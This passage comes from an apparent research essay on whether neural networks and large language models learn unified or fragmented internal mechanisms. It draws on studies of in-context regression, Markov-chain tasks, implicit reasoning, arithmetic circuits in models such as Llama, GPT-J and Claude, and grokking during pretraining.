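Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained networks on separate sets of 100,000 faces, and the networks learned nearly the same function. What they learned therefore hardly depended on which faces they were trained on, which is stronger evidence against memorisation than a good average score on new images.

Matching outputs from two networks are not evidence that either is unified. The two skull networks compute the same function, but only the evolved one is unified. Two networks trained in the same way might even produce the same outputs because both are fractured. If each has learned one accurate mechanism for the left half of a face and another for the right half, their outputs will match.

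Some of the agreement also comes from the networks' design. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their networks remove noise by shrinking parts of the image along wave-like patterns that follow its contours. The networks still used such patterns on artificial images for which they were not the best choice, so the preference does not come from the data alone. The networks were convolutional, so they apply the same weights at every position in an image. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) lists this weight sharing among the possible reasons diffusion models can produce new images. Without any learning, it lets a network reuse weights for shifted copies of a pattern, but not for mirror images, such as the two halves of a face.

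A weight sweep like the one Kumar and colleagues ran on the skull would be a more direct test. If one weight changed both eyes together in a network trained on 100,000 faces, but not in a network trained on 1,000, that would be evidence of holistic unification.

### How many tasks it takes to learn a method

Language models can often pick up a new task from a few examples in their prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied a small version of this ability in which they could control the number of tasks.

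Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. A prompt contains up to 16 examples from one task. Each example pairs an input x, also a list of eight numbers, with an answer y = w·x plus a little noise. (The dot product w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products.) The transformer has to predict each answer from the examples before it. Raventós and colleagues fixed a set of M tasks before training and drew fresh inputs for every prompt, so they could add more tasks or more examples of the same tasks. These correspond to the two ways of adding data in the skull experiment.

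They compared the transformer with two formulas. The memorising formula assumes that the prompt comes from one of the M training tasks. It estimates w as a weighted average of those tasks, giving more weight to tasks that fit the prompt:

w_mem = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

It has the same form as the average that makes a diffusion model copy its training images. The general formula, known as ridge regression, works out w from the prompt alone:

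w_gen = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X holds the prompt's inputs, y holds its answers, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the variance of the noise.

Suppose each task is a single number w, the training tasks were "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 3", and the prompt shows that 1 gives 5 and 2 gives 10. The correct output for an input of 3 is then 15. With σ² = 0.25, the memorising formula puts almost all its weight on "multiply by 3", the closer of the two training tasks, and predicts 9. The general formula estimates w as 25 / 5.25, or about 4.76, and predicts 14.3.

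With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising formula and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks rose, it moved towards the general formula. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks by adding more examples of the same tasks. Below the threshold, at least from about 1,000 tasks upwards, the extra examples made the transformer less like the general formula. Above it, they made the transformer more like the general formula, even though the memorising formula would have given a lower training loss. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

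When the transformer was trained on too few tasks, extra examples of those tasks made it worse at new ones. This is the clearest evidence so far that the number of cases matters separately from the number of examples.

The transformer was also doing more than covering the space of possible tasks more densely. As the amount of numbers in each task doubled from 8 to 16 and then to 32, the threshold only roughly doubled each time, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially. Above the threshold, the transformer also did as well as the general formula on tasks halfway between two training tasks, which were far from anything it had seen.

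Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the predictions less accurate. In the smaller transformer, extra layers or wider embeddings raised the threshold, presumably because they left more room to store tasks.

The variety of the tasks matters too. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes transformers trained on tasks from a cap centred on one pole of a sphere. They could solve tasks near the opposite pole only when the cap extended about 120° from its centre, regardless of the number of dimensions. A trillion nearly identical images of skulls might therefore help a network less than a smaller, more varied collection.

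### A general method can come first and then disappear

With a moderate number of tasks, transformers can generalise first and memorise later, the reverse of the order seen in grokking. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, repeated the regression experiment and followed the transformers through training. At intermediate values of M, the transformers first approached the general formula and later drifted to the memorising one, so their performance on new tasks improved and then worsened. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces part of this pattern in a simplified model, whose test loss rose during training with 10 tasks and fell throughout with 100.

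Carroll and colleagues explain the reversal as a changing trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. The general method is simpler, so it has an advantage early on. The memorising method fits the training tasks better, and this matters more as training continues. Modular addition has no such trade-off, because both circuits can fit the training examples perfectly.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the trade-off into a formula. For a transformer trained for N steps on D tasks, the balance between the two methods is:

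η = γN^(1−α)ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)

Compared with the general method, the memorising method's loss on the training tasks is lower by ΔL and its complexity is higher by ΔK. The transformer leans towards memorising when η is positive and towards the general method when it is negative. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each method needs, then adjusting the result with a fitted exponent, β. After fitting only α, β and γ, they could predict the transformers' outputs very closely throughout training, on regression and two other kinds of task.

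As tasks are added, the memorising method has more to store, so ΔK rises. New tasks also increasingly resemble old ones, so ΔL tends to shrink. Both changes delay the point at which memorising takes over, so the number of steps before it does grows faster than the number of tasks. A similar argument would apply to skulls if a network had to store a separate half for each one.

It is less clear whether the general method ever becomes permanent. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller transformer for four times as long, up to 2 million steps, and the threshold did not move. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the earlier claim and report a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. But they found this drift on a different problem, estimating the mix of balls in an urn, so both observations could be right.

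In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found two thresholds, which may help to reconcile them. Their tasks were Markov chains, sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities for moving between them. A transformer could predict the next state by counting what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. Or it could identify which of the K training chains it was reading and recall that chain's table.

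| Number of training chains | What the transformer learned |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | It memorised the chains and never learned the full general method |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It learned the general method, then eventually memorised the chains |
| More than about 7,000 | It should keep the general method indefinitely |

The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. It roughly doubled when the researchers slowed only the general circuit's learning, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain it was reading. The critical number of cases therefore depends on more than the data. The upper threshold seems to depend on how many chains the network can store. The researchers extrapolated it from how long the general method lasted, which grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², so halving the gap between K and 7,000 made the method last about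 four times as long.

Gibson and colleagues also looked inside the networks and traced the general method to one circuit, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what came next. The same circuit handles every chain, including new ones, so it is a good example of a single mechanism used wherever it applies.

The memorising circuit was less fragmented than its name suggests, because only its stored tables were specific to each chain. It used one shared route to identify the chain and another to look up its probabilities. Inserting the internal signal that identifies chain B while the network was reading chain A made the network predict as if it were reading B. A network can therefore share much of its circuitry across cases and still fail on a new one.

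### Facts that a network has to store twice

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang and colleagues studied a task closer to reasoning in language. They trained transformers on basic facts, such as "Anna's teacher is Ben" and "Ben's employer is Cleo", and on inferred facts that combine two of them, such as "Anna's teacher's employer is Cleo". The transformers first memorised their training facts and only much later learned to combine facts to reach answers they had not seen.

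The ratio of inferred to basic facts affected generalisation more than the total amount of data did. According to *Grokking in the Wild* (2025), generalisation was slow at a ratio of about 3.6 and faster at ratios up to 18. Circuit efficiency may explain this. A network that memorises must store every inferred fact, while one that combines facts needs to store only the basic facts and the procedure for combining them. With 2,000 basic facts, raising the ratio from 3.6 to 18 increases the number of inferred facts from 7,200 to 36,000 but leaves the number of basic facts unchanged. Doubling both kinds of fact makes both solutions larger, so it has much less effect on which is more efficient.

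However, the grokked network's knowledge was still partly fractured. Wang and colleagues found that it kept separate copies of facts in its lower and upper layers. An ordinary transformer passes information through its layers once, in order, so after it finds Anna's teacher, Ben, in the lower layers, it has to look up Ben's employer in the upper ones.

The need for this duplication can cause failures in practice. If the network has learned Ben's employer only as a basic fact, nothing in training leads it to put a copy in the upper layers. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports that a fact seen only on its own could sometimes serve as the first step of a chain, but not as the second unless training had included examples of that step.

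The transformers did better on a second task, which was to compare two facts, such as two people's ages. They looked up both facts at the same time in the lower layers, so one copy of the facts was enough, and they could compare people whose ages had appeared only as basic facts. Both tasks involved grokking, so the difference in outcome came from how each task fits the order of the layers.

Researchers have therefore tried transformers that use the same weights in more than one layer, so that both steps can use a single stored copy. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) applies this idea to longer chains of facts, which ordinary transformers find hard to learn. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that transformers with shared weights followed the same reasoning path on combinations of familiar facts before and after grokking. Grokking mainly connected memorised facts to that existing path.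 With enough examples of both basic and combined facts, networks learned to handle new facts equally well without grokking. The study also concludes that a grokked network does not always use the general circuit.

### The optimists' case

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks trained on different data, and even on different media such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. This is the best-known general argument for optimism. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

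One of their reasons is the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis: "There are fewer representations that are competent for N ..." than for a smaller number of tasks. A model that has to solve more tasks therefore has fewer possible solutions. They add that larger models are more likely to find a shared solution and that deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

The counting argument alone doesn't establish that a single network's representations will be unified. A network can do well at both measuring distances and judging directions while using a separate map of the world for each. Adding tasks rules out separate maps only if the network lacks room for them or if training favours sharing. The regression and urn experiments also complicate the claim about size. Extra capacity raised the task threshold in the smaller regression transformer, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks penalised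 complexity less and memorised more. Those experiments used a fixed list of tasks, which a large enough network can store, so their results may not carry over to models trained on much more varied data.

A suitable network design can rule out some unwanted representations. In *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026) scrambled five hidden factors, each with five possible values, into a single input and trained a network on 30 tasks that depended on them. All the information passed through five groups of five neurons, and only the most active neuron in each group was switched on. They proved that if the tasks are varied enough and the network solves them perfectly, each group must represent exactly one factor. The network solved the tasks perfectly in three of five runs. This supports the idea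 that many tasks can lead a network to represent factors separately, but the researchers had built the right number of groups into the network.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis without such a bottleneck. The "world" was the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Park trained transformers on code numbers for the cities and the answers to geometric questions about them, but never on the coordinates themselves. The seven kinds of question included the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, and whether two line segments cross.

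Park compared the networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score for how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. It is 1 if the arrangements match apart from rotation and overall size, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Networks trained on a single task often arranged the cities quite differently. Training on two or three tasks raised the average similarity to about 0.85 in the later layers, even between networks that had no task in common. The single-task networks were about equally accurate, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. (The exception was the line-crossing task, which no network learned alone but which they learned alongside any other task.)

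This is good evidence that more tasks lead networks towards a common representation. But in Park's single-task runs, the arrangement of the cities was largely fixed within the first 15% of training, while accuracy continued to rise, so the common representation doesn't seem to come from repairing a fragmented one late in training.

Similarity between networks also cannot show whether one network uses a single map for all its tasks. Park's second experiment tests this more directly. Park took a network trained on all seven tasks and taught it about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, using questions of only one kind. If every task relies on one map, learning where the new cities are should improve the network's answers on every task. Training on angle questions did this, but after training on distance questions, the network could use the new cities only for distances.

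Networks trained only on distance had also differed most from the other single-task networks. Training on distance and a second task together often made the network worse at using the new cities than training on the second task alone. When training included distance questions, the errors in reading the new cities' positions from the network's activations were nearly ten times as large. A network that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed those cities as accurately as any others, so the location itself did not cause the errors.

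Park considers two explanations. The network's map may be fractured, or the tasks may share a map while gradient descent on distance questions stores new cities elsewhere. The evidence doesn't show which is right, because it is correlational and only one of the seven tasks behaved this way. An experimenter could try to find out by shifting a familiar city's position in the network's activations and asking all seven kinds of question about it. If the distance answers changed along with the others, the map would be shared and the problem would be in how the network learns. If they stayed the same, the network would probably be getting distances from a separate source.

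## Evidence from large language models

Internet text includes addition in price lists, physics problems, recipes and computer code, so a language model trained on it has had many chances to merge separate ways of adding. Freeborn expects deep learning systems in general to have fragmented competence, but leaves language models for separate treatment. Other researchers have studied the internal processes language models use to add. Most of these studies examine models after training, so they can show how unified the arithmetic is, but not how it became that way.

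### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with 6 to 70 billion weights. They gave each model short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and used activation patching, which means replacing one component's activation with its activation from a different prompt and measuring how much the answer changes.

In these models, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where neurons in the middle and later layers build up the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to build it. Many each respond to a simple pattern. For example, one neuron is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range.

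Several such rules together can identify an answer that no single rule could. In an invented example, one rule favours answers between 150 and 180, another favours answers ending in 8, and a third favours answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158 fits the third.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons by type of rule, then switched off the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fitted the rule, and generally fell less on other problems. They call this arrangement a "bag of heuristics".

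When the model got a problem wrong, the matching neurons gave less support to the right answer than when it got one right. A shortage of rules wasn't the cause, because the problems it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average.

Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. This separation may be proper factoring for addition and multiplication, but it may be duplication for addition and subtraction, since subtraction reverses addition.

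The study also examined one model, Pythia-6.9B, every 10,000 training steps from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final heuristics accumulated gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that kept their role until the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the model had no other working mechanism.

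More training produced more heuristics, and no general procedure replaced them. This is evidence against holistic unification in this model, at least for arithmetic and over this period. But the model could already do arithmetic fairly well at step 23,000, so the study would have missed any earlier reorganisation.

### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two-digit numbers by rotation, like the small networks that grok modular addition. This account is very different from that of Nikankin and colleagues, who also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

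They describe a model's activation for the number a as:

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a table of fitted coefficients, and T is the number of steps in a full turn of each circle. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. Position along the line gives a number's rough size, and position on the circle with T = 10 gives its last digit.

For example, when adding 36 and 59 on the circle with T = 10, 36 is 0.6 of a turn from the start, ignoring whole turns, and 59 is 0.9. These add up to 1.5 turns, which is the same position as half a turn, where every number ending in 5 sits. On the circle with T = 100, the two numbers are at 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn, which add up to 0.95, the position of 95.

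To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum and inserted an activation for a number from a second sum. Inserting the full activation raised the score of the second sum's answer by 8.34 points. An approximation built from the helix raised it by 7.21, but a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. Layers 14 to 18 appear to build a helix for the sum, which layers 19 to 27 turn into an answer.

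Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that performs the addition by combining the two helices into one. Their evidence was also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models at addition (98%, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia). GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, which suggests that it stores two-digit and three-digit numbers differently.

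The two descriptions may be compatible. A neuron that reads the circle with T = 10 responds to numbers with similar last digits, so it could look like a last-digit heuristic. One that reads the circle with T = 100 could look like a rule for a range of numbers. But a shared way of storing numbers doesn't imply a shared way of adding them, because many separate rules could use the same helix.

### Parallel pathways in Claude

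In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. They built an approximate copy of it in which 30 million "features" replace the neurons. Each feature is active on few inputs, and many have a recognisable meaning. The researchers traced how features affected one another on a given prompt, then suppressed or activated them in the real model to test the result.

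Lindsey and colleagues found that the model calculated 36 + 59 through two parallel pathways. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other worked out that it ended in 5. Neither could produce 95 alone, so the pathways do different parts of the calculation rather than duplicate each other. The last-digit features were also active where the text contained no explicit sum, such as when the model predicted the publication year of a numbered journal volume. This suggests that at least part of the mechanism serves several contexts.

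In another example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", partly by activating features for Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model therefore reused the same route from a state to its capital for both states. But it also had a more specific shortcut that led to Austin without using the Texas features.

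These examples show that shared mechanisms exist, but not that they are typical. The published cases come from the prompts on which the method gave satisfying insight, which were only about a quarter of those tried.

### The same sum in numerals, words and code

Three studies from 2026 address more directly whether a model uses separate mechanisms for adding bricks and adding apples. They vary the form of a problem while keeping the arithmetic the same.

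de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models 2,000 additions and subtractions in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The models had between 0.6 and 32 billion weights. For each format, the researchers estimated which 1% of neurons had most influence on the model's answers. They then divided the number of neurons that two formats shared by the number that appeared in either.

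| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in each set also belong to the other. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005, so even the Italian figure is well above chance. Models with more overlap between numerals and English words were more accurate on the English problems (correlation 0.75).

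These models seem to have one fairly good way of adding, which they often fail to use when the numbers are words. This explains the low overlaps better than a separate adder for each language does. When a model made little use of its numeral circuit on a problem in words, it almost always got the answer wrong, but if it had a good second adder for words, it should often have been right. The models still fail to apply one concept everywhere, but extra practice might fix this by connecting words to the existing adder, without merging any adders.

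Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found more sharing on easier problems, such as 2 × 1 + 3. In five models, they identified each task's circuit, the connections most important for that task, and tested whether it could do another task when every other connection carried activations from an altered prompt. The circuits for numerals and number words were relatively similar and worked on similar sets of tasks. Llama3.1-8B got 96.0% of these problems right in numerals and 85.2% in words.

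Spelling out the same expression without calculating the answer relied on a noticeably different circuit, so the circuit depended more on the required ability than on the symbols. Circuits for arithmetic and grammar were also largely separate, as we would hope to see in a factored network. However, Kisako and colleagues warn that a small overlap does not prove independence, because a few connections can matter a great deal to several tasks.

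Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared the neurons that three Llama models use for arithmetic presented as symbols, Python code and word problems. The overlap between formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged the models' arithmetic in all three formats, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

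The researchers then looked for calculations that the model got right as code or a word problem but wrong in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons' activations per layer corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of failed multiplications, while copying those of random neurons corrected almost none.

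Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model handles the formats with one circuit in different states. But they copied activations from layer 16 onwards, and by layer 19 a simple classifier could usually read the answer from the model's activations. The copying may therefore have carried over a finished answer instead of restoring the calculation. The experiment shows that the model uses the same machinery to produce an answer in each format, but it could still calculate that answer separately for each format beforehand.

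The shared neurons did not always keep exactly the same role either. On average, only 30.6% received an identical set of heuristic labels in all three formats (53.9% for addition), although the labels overlapped substantially.

The three studies give little sign of a separate, complete adder for each format. They show a partly shared mechanism that models use more reliably for some formats than for others. None of the studies compared sums about different kinds of object, such as the pencils and chickens in Kumar and colleagues' example.

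### Sharing across languages

A language model could also keep separate concepts for each language it knows. To test this, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time and triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then translated into the language of the question.

The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This is one of the few measurements of sharing at different model sizes, and it favours representational optimism. But like the comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-4, it cannot separate the effect of more data from the effects of size and other changes. It also compares two finished models, so it doesn't show whether the larger one merged concepts that were initially separate or shared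 them from the start.

In the study by de Varda and colleagues, every model's English circuit overlapped most with its numeral circuit. Holistic unification would predict this if English sums are the most common in the training text. However, the researchers did not count how often each kind of sum appeared in that text, and number words also differ in how a model splits them into pieces. A stronger test would train otherwise identical models on different amounts of Italian arithmetic.

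### Looking for grokking in OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They used ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text through only a few of them.

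The researchers took 10,000 samples of training text and 10,000 test questions in each of four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry. They classed a training sample as memorised from checkpoint t* if its loss ℓ met two conditions at every later checkpoint t:

ℓ(t) ≤ ε and |ℓ(t) − ℓ(T)| ≤ δ

T is the final checkpoint, and ε and δ are small thresholds. In other words, the loss had to become low and stay close to its final value.

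This is a much weaker test than the one in grokking experiments. A model can predict a passage well either because it has stored the passage or because it has learned rules that apply to it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a passage may settle before the model has trained on it. The model may therefore have predicted some of their "memorised" text by generalising.

Accuracy on the test questions began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised enough samples in this sense, and the lag was longer in mathematics and code. Li and colleagues report "local grokking", in which the model groks different groups of data at different times rather than all at once.

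To find it, they grouped training samples by when the model memorised them and test questions by when it began to answer them consistently. They then paired groups with similar content. In all four mathematical pairs they show, accuracy jumped after the training loss had levelled off. But the grouping produces part of this pattern. If we select questions that a model answers consistently from step 300,000 onwards, their average accuracy will rise by then, whatever the reason. The delay between memorising the samples and answering the questions is more informative, but it may arise because answering questions is harder than predicting text.

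Li and colleagues also looked for a change inside the model. They listed the main experts that each sample used in each layer and counted the fewest edits needed to turn one sample's list into another's. For example, the lists 3-7-2-5 and 3-7-4-5 are one edit apart. The average distance rose as the model memorised samples, then fell after their loss had settled. It fell most steeply in the early layers but increased in the final layer.

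This seems to be the closest anyone has come to measuring how sharing changes during pretraining, and the direction is encouraging. The distance also had correlations between −0.93 and −0.98 with test accuracy, whereas training loss had no consistent relationship with accuracy.

Those correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Li and colleagues excluded the checkpoints before accuracy began its steady rise, and their rank correlations are consistent with only four to six remaining checkpoints in each area. With so few points, almost any quantity that changes steadily during training would correlate strongly with accuracy.

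Using the same experts does not mean using the same mechanism either, because one expert contains many neurons. Kumar and colleagues had already pointed out that a mixture of experts could either keep unrelated abilities apart or force several experts to learn the same principle separately.

### How pretraining differs from grokking experiments

A network in a typical grokking experiment sees the same few thousand examples hundreds or thousands of times. A language model sees most of its training text only once or a few times. Storing a passage word for word lowers its later loss only if the passage comes up again, so pure memorisation pays less. (Small sums are an exception, because there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and many of them appear often.)

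Unlike a lookup table, a heuristic also works on new text. Pretraining on fresh text therefore discourages lookup tables but does much less to discourage heuristics or duplicate procedures. Grokking experiments provide little evidence about either of these.

Weight decay also works differently in large models. They commonly use a weight decay of 0.1 with a peak learning rate of around 0.0003. Without an opposing gradient, these settings would halve a weight in about 23,000 steps, compared with about 700 at typical grokking settings. Pretraining can last for hundreds of thousands of steps, so the total effect isn't negligible. But text is never fully predictable, so the gradient doesn't fade as it does when a small network has fitted its whole table, and it continues to oppose weight decay throughout training.

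When developers run short of new text and repeat what they have, training conditions become more like those in grokking experiments. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models for many passes over a fixed amount of text and found that the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value. With regularisation tuned this way, larger models kept improving, whereas the standard approach eventually overfitted. This fits the idea that weight decay discourages memorisation. But they measured loss and benchmark scores, so their results don't show whether heavier weight decay also merged duplicate mechanisms.

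A language model also has to learn many abilities at once. Merging two ways of adding might improve only a tiny fraction of its predictions while disturbing weights that other abilities use, whereas in a network trained only on addition, any improvement to the adder affects the whole loss. The pressure to merge could therefore be weak in a language model, even one trained on billions of sums.

Kumar and colleagues add that the order of learning may encourage fracture. Schools teach arithmetic before calculus, but a language model is trained on both from the start. It needs some arithmetic to predict the next line of a calculus problem before its general arithmetic is reliable, so training may reward shortcuts that work only in calculus. This is plausible, but they do not test it. An experimenter could train two models on the same text, one with the arithmetic first, and compare the circuits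 each uses for sums inside calculus problems.

### Knowledge at the frontier

Even if abundant data unified a model's knowledge of common topics, new knowledge would remain a problem, because little has been written about new scientific hypotheses, algorithms and styles of art. Kumar and colleagues argue that unification through abundant data would therefore fail where it would be most valuable. They expected models to show "a clumsiness in grappling with novel material".

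In one of their examples, from spring 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded every time they asked for a picture of a man holding up a hand with an extra thumb, but failed every time they asked for the same picture with an ape. The model could evidently add a thumb to a hand, but it did not apply this ability to a less familiar kind of hand.

Kumar and colleagues accept, however, that a model can still do well on a topic for which it lacks data if it can apply general principles learned elsewhere. The objection therefore depends on how much of the frontier a model can reach with concepts it already knows well, and on whether it can use those concepts outside the contexts in which it learned them.

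In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a finite set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026).

The model could not have copied this result, because nobody had found it before, so it seems to have handled a new problem well. That should count against Kumar and colleagues' prediction that fracture makes models poor at new problems. Either this model's mathematical knowledge was less fractured than they feared, or fracture did less harm. They could reply that the proof, like the trained network's perfect image of a skull, shows only outward performance, but their prediction was also about outward performance.

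The disproof counts less against the objection as a whole. It was new, but points, distances and planes are among the best-covered concepts in mathematics. The success shows that a model can extend familiar concepts to an unsolved problem, but not that it can do equally well in a field where even the basic concepts are rare in its training data. Mathematics also has an advantage over many frontier subjects, because people and software can check whether a proof is correct.

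The proof also does not show whether the model's representations are unified, because a model with fractured representations could still find a valid proof. If it writes out its reasoning, it can state a rule and apply it step by step, even if its weights contain several partial versions of that rule. Further training on mathematical problems could give it practice that ordinary text does not provide. A system that makes many attempts and discards the failures could also succeed with an unreliable method.

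Teaching a model a new operation would be more revealing. A researcher could invent one, train the model on it using only numerals, and then test the model on it in words, in code and inside a longer proof. If the model represents operations in a unified way, it should be able to use the new one in every form without further training. Activation patching could then show whether the model uses the same neurons for every form. Outside researchers can run this test on open models, but not on the internal model that disproved Erdős's conjecture, because patching requires access to the model's weights.
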